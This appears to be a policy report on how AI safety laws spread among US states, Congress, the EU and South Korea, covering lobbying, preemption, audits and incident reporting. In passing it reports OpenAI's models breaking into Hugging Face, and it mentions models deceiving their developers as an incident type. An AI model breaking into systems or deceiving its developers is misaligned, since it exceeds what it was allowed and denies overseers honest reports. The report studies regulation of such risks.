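| Kept or added | Published framework and incident reports | 72-hour reports and a new state office | Annual audit, with rules on who can do it |

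Illinois kept its audit requirement, and the clearest differences from the other two cases were OpenAI's support for the bill and Governor Pritzker's enthusiasm for it. Trade groups alone could not stop a bill that two of the leading companies it regulated had endorsed. Illinois also had less to fear from upsetting the industry, because most of the companies are headquartered elsewhere. Delay can't explain why the audit survived, since legislators cut California's even though it would not have started until 2030. Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

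### Why large developers support these laws

OpenAI had spent the previous year trying to avoid state rules. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked the federal government for protection from "overly burdensome state laws". By May 2026, with Congress deadlocked, the company wanted large Democratic states to copy one another's AI rules. Lehane told Politico that these states were going to regulate AI anyway and that the open question was how.

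Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that a federal law would be best, but that until there is one, "states can move us there by passing laws that mirror one another." These laws should share a core of a published framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane accepts that sponsors sometimes need other provisions to win votes, but warns: "Without that discipline, we risk policy creep and a patchwork of state laws". Lehane argues that differences between state laws would confuse consumers and divert developers' resources from safety, and that states lack the classified information and technical staff to manage national security risks.

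A company that sells the same model everywhere benefits commercially from a single standard. The first two core duties also added little burden for OpenAI, because it already published a safety framework and had signed the EU code, which requires one. The small burden explains support for SB 53's approach better than support for the Illinois audit, which neither earlier state law required.

State laws can also help a company get the federal law it wants. Lehane writes that the size of the three states should make it easier to build their approach into a national regime. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, similarly told reporters that laws like it make federal action more likely. A company and a legislator can agree on this while hoping for different federal laws. Lehane wants a federal standard to replace a potential patchwork of state laws, and a standard could do that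 without being stricter than the state laws.

Critics object that matching laws can keep standards low. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would turn it into a ceiling. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab raised the same worry with Schweikert, asking whether the modest rules would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. Adding to this concern, Lehane told Politico that the plan copies the industry's success with state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely regarded as giveaways because people could not sue over violations.

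The audit is the best answer to these critics because it shows that the shared standard can rise. But the standard rose because Illinois departed from the earlier text, which a strict matching rule would have prevented.

Real concern about the risk may also be part of the explanation. In August 2026, a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company's own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forkast (2026) reports that in September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one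 on standards for AI auditors. A company that wanted only the lightest uniform rule would not have asked for these measures.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes a less flattering reading from Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company. He said costly duties could become a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI had warned Newsom of the same effect a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements, saying that large firms could absorb costs that startups could not. For now, the $500 million threshold limits this effect by exempting small rivals from the heaviest duties, but the effect would grow if California extended the new requirements to them. Kimura thought the rules could protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary.

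A governor who vetoes AI safety rules may still pursue regulation later. Two years after rejecting the tougher rules in SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The incidents of that summer had weakened the argument that the risks were speculative.

### Lobbying over chatbot bills

Companies face different opponents on chatbot bills than on frontier AI bills. Small policy groups that few voters have heard of do much of the advocacy for frontier bills. Bereaved parents and well-known child-safety organizations support chatbot bills, so a company that openly opposes such a bill risks its reputation.

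OpenAI's December 2025 ballot measure in California appeared designed to compete with a stricter one from Common Sense Media, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the stricter measure. The two measures were then merged. Encode and Fairplay objected to the merged version, but much of its framework went into the bill that became Adam's Law. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in August that it strongly supported that bill.

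OpenAI helped write the framework for a law it later endorsed. This gave it more influence than an opponent usually gets. Child-safety groups still gained a good deal, including mandatory risk assessments and audits. The later audit date for smaller operators matches a startup group's complaint about costs, but it is less clear who sought the other cuts to the bill.

Families can still sue under Adam's Law if a chatbot actually harms a child. None of the three frontier laws gives injured members of the public a similar right. Visible victims probably help explain the difference, because a legislator who removes the right to sue from a chatbot bill may have to defend that choice to a victim's parent at a hearing.

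Child safety may also help OpenAI reach Republican states. Lehane suggested to Politico that AI safety laws there could focus more on children. OpenAI has endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who was running for governor of Tennessee.

### Election spending

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. In December 2025, the super PAC network Leading the Future announced its first candidate ads, which supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and opposed Bores, who was running for the US House. Politico reports that the network had spent well over $1 million against Bores by May 2026. Other super PACs, backed by Meta and Google, had by then spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

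While OpenAI was asking states to adopt laws like California's, its president, Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign attacking Bores, the sponsor of New York's law. Brockman's donations are not the company's, but that distinction may not matter to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next frontier bill.

Supporters of regulation also used money. Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign while she was deciding what to do with RAISE. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

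The results of these races are poor evidence of what the money achieved, because donors often support candidates who were likely to win anyway and voters in a House race care about many issues besides AI. The spending could also change a bill without changing any election result. The first ad against Bores appeared months before the primary, in the same week that Hochul's proposed rewrite became public, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul. A better measure would be whether legislators in the targeted states sponsor fewer or weaker AI bills in 2027 than similar legislators elsewhere.

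## How federal pressure changes what states pass

State legislators face pressure from Washington as well as lobbying by companies. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have proposed banning state AI laws, challenged them in court and threatened to withhold money from states that pass them. Diffusion researchers would call this coercion. This pressure could reduce the number of state AI laws or push legislators toward subjects that federal officials have agreed to leave to the states.

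### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, while allowing laws that help the industry, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that aren't mainly about money out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet infrastructure, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A later compromise shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

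President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order on December 11, 2025. Brennen reports that the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding BEAD money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the order required the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. Under the order, federal preemption should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centers.

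An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court, and only Congress can pass the preemption law the order asked for. Much of the order's early effect therefore depended on whether legislators took the threat seriously.

The best-documented enforcement action by December 2026 was in Colorado, where the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 AI Act. Colorado's leaders had promised to revise that law long before that. In July, Brennen reported only that the Commerce Department had been told to explore withholding broadband money, and named no state that had lost funds.

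The pressure did not stop the states with the strongest frontier laws. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order. In November, California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with legislators from January to carry out Newsom's proposals for safety standards and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

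The administration's view of frontier AI changed in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Brennen notes that by July the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds. It could still argue that states shouldn't be the ones to regulate such models, but it was harder to argue that the models needed no regulation.

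### The number of states that acted

The number of states that enacted an AI law by July fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, a steeper drop than in the number of laws. This would make sense if federal pressure deterred states with little interest in AI but did not affect committed ones.

But the legislative calendar explains part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would avoid this problem, although interest in AI grew between those years.

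Party control made little difference to whether states enacted AI laws. Brennen found that 61% of states with Republican trifectas (14 states) and 69% of those with Democratic ones (11 states) had done so. Two more Republican states would have closed the gap. If Republican legislators had held back out of loyalty to Trump, the gap should have been larger.

The threat to broadband funds suggests another test, since states with more money at stake should have been less likely to act. Brennen's averages fit this pattern only when California, which had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026, is counted among the states that had not acted. On that count, states that had acted had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD funding, while the rest had $920.9 million. Brennen also calculated the averages with California counted as having enacted a law. As published, those figures reverse the order, with $873.7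 million for states with laws and $779.6 million for states without.

Brennen appears to have swapped the last two figures. You can calculate California's own funding from the change in either group's average, and the two results should match. The published figures give $4.7 billion from one group and $3.7 billion from the other. Swapping the two figures gives about $1.86 billion from both.

| Average BEAD funding | States with 2026 AI laws | States without |
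|---|---|---|
| Before California acted | $742.2 million | $920.9 million |
| With California, as published | $873.7 million | $779.6 million |
| With California, figures swapped back | $779.6 million | $873.7 million |
| Same, but leaving out Texas | $779.6 million | About $745 million |

On the corrected figures, counting California's laws cuts the gap in BEAD funding roughly in half. Texas accounts for the rest. It has the largest BEAD allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion, and had no regular legislative session in 2026. Assuming Texas passed no AI law in a special session, the other states without laws have slightly smaller allocations than the states that acted.

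One or two large states determine the averages, so the averages are little help in judging whether the threat worked. Total funding is a crude measure of what a state could lose. Money that a state has already spent is harder to withhold, and a small grant may matter more to a poor rural state than a large one does to California. A better measure would be broadband money not yet paid out, either per resident or as a share of the state's budget.

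### The shift toward exempt subjects

State laws shifted toward the exempt subjects in 2026. Chatbot laws, many aimed at protecting children, spread to both Republican and Democratic states. States had passed 28 data center laws by July, only one more than a year earlier, but their content had changed. For 15 years, such laws had mostly given data centers tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma required electric companies to make large customers pay the costs they cause, Alabama set up a state review of large electricity contracts, and Idaho limited where data centers could get water for cooling.

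Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the exemptions may have made legislators less afraid to act on them. Voters had their own reasons to care about teenagers' safety and electricity bills. The change in data center laws also began in 2025, before the order.

Some of the other changes don't fit the exemptions. States passed more rules on health insurers' use of AI and on pricing, neither of which is among the exempt subjects that Brennen lists. Chatbot laws also went beyond children, with several states, including Republican-run Georgia and Iowa, requiring reminders for adults. A legislature that wanted to stay safely within the exemption would have covered only minors.

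The order also cannot explain why frontier bills became milder. In July 2025, five months before Trump signed it, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that several states had shifted from liability toward transparency after the controversy over SB 1047. It cited bills in California, New York and Michigan that required developers to publish safety protocols.

To separate federal pressure from voters' wishes, researchers could compare states that had a lot of broadband money at risk with similar states that had little. Suppose bills on exempt subjects rose from 20% to 50% of AI bills in the first group and from 20% to 40% in the second. Voters' concerns could explain the 20-point rise in both groups, and the threat to funding could plausibly explain the extra 10 points in the first. The comparison would only work if this share had been changing similarly in both groups before the order and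 their voters wanted similar things. Researchers should count bills as well as laws, because a legislator who fears losing federal money may never file the bill.

This would still miss the threat of lawsuits, which applies to every state. To test the effect of that threat, researchers could compare equally popular rules, some of which the order exempts and some of which it doesn't. Chatbot rules for children and for adults are a possible pair, if polls show similar support for both. If sponsors dropped the adult rules more often after December 2025 than before, and popularity had not changed, the order would be a likely reason.

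### From state laws to federal bills

States still influence Congress despite federal pressure on them. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The draft's sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers borrow heavily from the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

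The draft borrowed the states' computing and revenue thresholds for large developers. It took California's deadline for reporting incidents rather than the shorter one in New York and Illinois. It required outside audits, as Illinois does, but it required them every six months and had the auditors also judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough. The auditors would need a federal license, under a system much like the one Virginia's legislature had reduced to a study.

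The draft also changed some state provisions. It would have required companies to report incidents even if they caused no actual harm, so it might have covered the break-ins of summer 2026 that the state definitions mostly miss. But it left out cases where a model deceives its developer, and it dropped the registration systems in New York and Illinois.

In return for these duties, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as being "federalized" in an explanatory document, though the draft itself does not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have preempted California's law requiring summaries of training data. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use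 AI, which would have protected most chatbot laws.

More than 200 state legislators, from 42 states and both parties, signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already been running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet, but thought its preemption of state law made it "net-negative as written".

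Obernolte and Trahan responded by narrowing the preemption clause. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would have barred only new state rules on catastrophic risk, in areas such as audits, transparency and incident reports. It left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

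The July bill also divided developers into three tiers. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), all frontier developers would report on new models and serious incidents, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years would also publish a framework and hire an auditor to check that they followed it. Only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. King, who supports the bill, points out that a research lab could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid this review if it had no revenue.

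A Senate draft went further on both safety and preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on September talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The first two provisions resemble ones that states had rejected, in SB 1047 and in the first version of RAISE, though the negotiators may not have taken them from there. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and in October *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the bill as a long way from a deal.

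By then the House had also stalled. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bills that followed no longer tried to stop states from going further. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act the same week. The table compares these three bills with the earlier proposals. Its information on the three comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

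| Proposal in 2026 | Similar state provisions | Main federal additions | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frameworks, model reports, 15-day incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits | Licensed auditors who judge whether safeguards are adequate | Three-year freeze on laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports, audits | Tiers of developers; emergency power to suspend a model | Bars new state rules on catastrophic risk |
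| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, as in SB 1047 | Power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Outside checks on developers | New risk category for self-improving AI; power to block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December | Outside checks on developers | Federal approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
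| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Frameworks and incident reports | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability | Stronger state laws survive |

As of December 4, none of the three newest proposals was law. The SAFE AI draft is the strictest and would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so state laws could remain the main source of binding rules well into 2028 even if Congress passed it quickly.

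Federal and Californian ideas about self-improving AI are similar, probably because both groups of drafters were reacting to the same incidents and the same warnings about faster AI research. Newsom's recommendations came out on November 18, and Trahan's revised bill, with its new risk category, followed a day later, so the similarity may not come from copying.

The evidence is stronger that state resistance influenced the preemption clauses, because the sponsors asked for comments and then changed the part that state legislators had attacked. But consumer groups and House Democrats also objected, and in November Democrats won control of the next Congress, so state resistance was not the only influence. Giving up preemption may be why Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. Maloy, a Utah Republican, however, backs the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for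 Utah and other states to write their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on September 29, 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by that date. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

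The Accord could help the Illinois audit clause spread. Trade groups had argued that Illinois had no qualified auditors to rely on. If six large companies hire auditors a year before the first Illinois audits can begin, legislators elsewhere will have an answer to that objection. The companies will also have less to lose from a state law that requires what they already do.

It could also have the opposite effect, by giving legislators a reason to think the problem is solved. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, whereas Illinois can penalize a large developer that skips its audit.

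### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

A federal floor sets minimum duties that apply everywhere and lets states add stricter ones, while a ceiling stops states from going beyond the federal rule. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, companies would still have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and other states could copy the shorter deadline. If it set 15 days as a ceiling, the shorter deadlines would no longer apply.

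A federal minimum would leave states with less reason to copy the basic frontier template, because every resident would already be covered. Fewer states might pass frontier laws, but legislators and advocates in those that did would probably try additions such as audits, shorter deadlines or a right to sue. A state might still copy a federal duty so that its own attorney general could enforce it, especially if it expected weak federal enforcement.

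A ceiling would stop that process and could deprive Congress of evidence it needs to improve its own rules. If the June draft's three-year freeze had become law in early 2027, it would have lasted until 2030 and probably displaced the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper. Unless Congress renewed the freeze and the duties, states would have regained their powers just as the federal requirements ended.

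The July bill would have had a different effect because it targeted new state obligations. If courts had interpreted it as leaving existing laws in place, California, New York and Illinois could have kept their rules, but no other state could have copied them. Such a clause gives states a reason to pass laws before it takes effect, as North Carolina's towns did before the state preempted local smoking rules.

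Legislators who can't regulate frontier models may also put more effort into subjects they can still regulate, such as chatbots. But the line between the two is unclear. The June draft defined development as anything a developer does before deployment, so a company could have argued that this definition covered the risk assessments in California's Adam's Law. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that rules on training, testing or design would be the hardest to classify.

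One argument for a federal ceiling, which King makes for the July bill, is that conflicting state rules could force companies to build separate products or leave some states. This argument is weak so far for frontier laws, because a company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest version of each duty. It would be stronger if California limited research on self-improving AI and another state set a different limit, because a lab can't easily run two research programs for the same model. A federal ceiling could also protect people better in the short term, because 47 states have no full frontier law and the July bill would have provided for reviews of whether the largest companies' safeguards were adequate, which no state does. Whether that protection is worth the loss of state power depends largely on how quickly Congress would update its rules as AI changed.

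## Whether AI safety rules spread between countries

Congress can override state laws but not the rules other countries set for American AI companies. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, before any US state had a frontier-safety law, and EU leaders hoped others would follow. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, and German chancellor Angela Merkel called for an AI counterpart to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. By 2022, six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted rules similar to the GDPR, according to Siegmann and Anderljung.

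The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. It can happen when companies follow EU rules across all their operations, when other jurisdictions pass similar laws, or both.

### Conditions for a Brussels effect

Building on Bradford's work, Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that make company-wide compliance with EU rules more likely:

- the EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it
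- the EU rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect
- EU officials can write workable rules and enforce them
- customers and suppliers don't leave when the rule raises costs or changes the product
- separate versions cost more than a single compliant one

The AI industry met several of these conditions in 2022. The EU accounted for an estimated 5% to 20% of world spending on AI, and a few multinational companies dominated the industry. For some rules, such as those requiring chatbot notices, a company can make a separate EU version of its product at little cost, but it may still show the notice everywhere if customers outside the EU see it as a sign of quality.

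Laws similar to the EU's can spread through four channels. A government may copy an EU rule because it expects the rule to work. The EU can promote its rules in international bodies. It can also use trade terms to press other countries to adopt them. Finally, companies that already comply with an EU rule may lobby for the same rule at home, so that local rivals face it too. Siegmann and Anderljung found this last channel demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

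A law can spread widely without having much effect. More than a dozen countries adopted rules based on the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, but people brought only 798 known claims under the directive from 2000 to 2016. Counting the countries that adopt an AI law could similarly overstate its effect.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. It covered the Commission's 2021 proposal, which focused on particular uses of AI and had no special duties for general-purpose models. They tentatively expected parts of the proposal to spread by both routes.

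| Forecast | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other countries would draw on the EU's requirements for high-risk AI | South Korea adopted a similar category. Colorado did too, but later dropped the main duties |
| Companies would apply some high-risk rules worldwide, such as those for medical devices | No test yet, because the EU has postponed these rules |
| Developers of general-purpose models might follow EU rules everywhere | Developers publish safety frameworks that anyone can read, but several did so before the EU required it |
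| The US was unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU | Mostly right, but Illinois has a firmer audit requirement |
| Federal US law was unlikely to copy the EU | Right so far. The main federal bills borrow from state laws |

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is the biggest setback for the forecast. The rules cover uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and most were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. It moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, since many of the technical standards they need are unfinished.

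Colorado had replaced its own high-risk AI law two months earlier. Both governments had placed duties on a wide range of ordinary businesses and changed the rules before those businesses had to comply, but this doesn't show that either government influenced the other.

The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. With this addition, the European Commission's *AI Act* guide lists nine banned practices. Dozens of US states had legislated on such images before the EU added this ban.

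Siegmann and Anderljung warn that a similar law outside the EU doesn't show a Brussels effect unless the EU helped cause it. They suggest checking which government acted first and tracing how the rule could have spread. The dates when laws passed can mislead, since a draft may influence other countries before it becomes law. They also apply the warning to one of their own predictions, about rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves. If more countries adopted such rules, Siegmann and Anderljung would call it a California effect, because California passed a law on undisclosed bots in 2018.

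### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The final AI Act added duties for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. CSIS describes two levels of duties. Developers of models that take at least 10^23 computing operations to train must keep technical documents and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 operations, developers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can place a model below that threshold in the upper level if it poses a systemic risk.

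The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign the code promise to follow its procedures for meeting them. The code is easier to update than a statute, but it relies heavily on companies' own accounts of what they have done.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. New York and Illinois can each seek at most $3 million for a repeat violation of their frontier laws.

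The AI Office quickly used its new powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that it sent these formal requests on August 24. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter summarizes an open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to verify them.

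Enforcement of the rest of the Act is less advanced. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, notes that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their national contact points, which were due the previous August. National authorities will do much of the enforcement of the high-risk rules. If these authorities are weak, companies will have less reason to comply in Europe, let alone elsewhere.

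### What South Korea borrowed

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the law in a line of risk-based laws that began with the EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act. But its provisions have different origins, and the one on frontier safety draws more on the United States.

| Subject | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity from 10^25 operations | Risk-management plan and user protection from 10^26 operations, with results reported to the science ministry |
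| Risk categories | "High-risk" uses, with rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | "High-impact" uses, with rules in force |
| Banned uses | Nine practices | No such category |
| Labeling and notices | Notices for chatbots and deepfakes, and machine-readable marks on AI content | Transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI |
| Foreign companies | Covered if they supply the EU market | Covered if they affect Korean users or markets |

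South Korea's list of high-impact uses is the closest to the EU's. In CSET's translation, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* includes student assessment, as the EU's list does, and lets the government add areas that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, finds that South Korea initially moved toward an EU-style law covering the whole economy. Park attributes this partly to the incentives of the leading regulatory agency, so local politics helps explain why the EU model appealed.

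South Korea can't have learned from the effects of the EU's high-risk rules, because its own rules took effect 22 months before the EU's new start date. Its legislators could have learned from the design of the EU rules and the debate over them, but under the strict definition of learning, adopting the high-risk category without evidence of results was closer to imitation.

After considering rules abroad, South Korea's government chose the same compute threshold for frontier safety that the US had used, 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that developers above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. California instead makes companies publish their frameworks. The Korean approach gives officials information that the public may never see, which makes it harder for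 the public to notice when a company breaks its commitments.

South Korea was the first individual country to impose frontier duties. Officials called them a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks before the Korean law.

South Korea has also been cautious about enforcement. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the law's duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines. Companies therefore face less risk of penalties than the text of the law suggests.

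Other countries have borrowed from the EU to different degrees. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act has no high-risk category or fines, and relies on guidance and companies' cooperation. Vietnam's law, passed in December 2025, sorts AI systems by risk and requires labels on some AI-generated content. A bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 is closer to the EU's approach. It would ban some uses, regulate high-risk ones, and let people affected by an automated decision ask for an explanation and human review. These examples suggest that risk categories are more readily adopted than the EU's threshold for the most powerful models, though there are too few countries here to establish a pattern.

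### The EU code and US frontier laws

CSIS compared nine frontier-safety documents: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, a proposal by Anthropic, and the Seoul commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in May 2024. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least part of the framework. The documents differ much more in which models, risks and incidents they cover.

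| Subject | EU Act and code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Models from 10^25 operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Models above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, plus harm to society such as large-scale manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control |
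| Incident deadlines | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and under the text of the Illinois act; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Outside checks | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Annual audit in Illinois only |

As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. On those estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as a threshold of 10^26. Epoch's list omits models whose training compute it can't estimate, so the real numbers are probably higher.

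CSIS lists 15 days as the usual deadline for incident reports in Illinois, but the act sets 72 hours. The EU code covers break-ins that hurt nobody, which the state definitions mostly don't cover. But the broad definition didn't guarantee prompt reporting. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in became public in July, when the Commission could not yet enforce the reporting duty.

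Outside checks are harder to rank, because the EU code's check covers more than the Illinois audit but is easier to avoid. The code calls for independent evaluation of the model itself, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. But a developer can skip the EU evaluation if its model resembles one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts.

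#### Copying, shared experts or company practice

The state laws contain few of the EU's distinctive choices, which suggests that the states did not copy the EU. New York's final law, by comparison, does contain some of California's distinctive choices. The states use a different computing threshold from the EU's and leave out harm to society. California and the EU code both have a 15-day deadline, but this is weak evidence of copying because it is only one shared number and it applies to different incidents.

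Some influence also ran from the United States to the EU. CSIS traces the computing threshold in the state laws to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and reports that EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold survives in three state laws and in South Korea. A rule can therefore keep spreading after the government that wrote it has dropped it.

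More of the resemblance between California's and the EU's rules comes from experts involved in both efforts. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired the EU code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, was vice-chair of the code's transparency group. Many advocacy groups and companies also took part in both efforts. CSIS concludes that the documents evolved together and doubts that the EU exported its model.

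These ties can explain shared ideas, but not which ones became law. Experts made the same proposal for outside evaluation to both the EU and California. Bengio argued during the drafting of the EU code that companies should not "grade their own homework". Local bargaining produced different results, with the code keeping outside evaluation in a reduced form and California removing its audit requirement.

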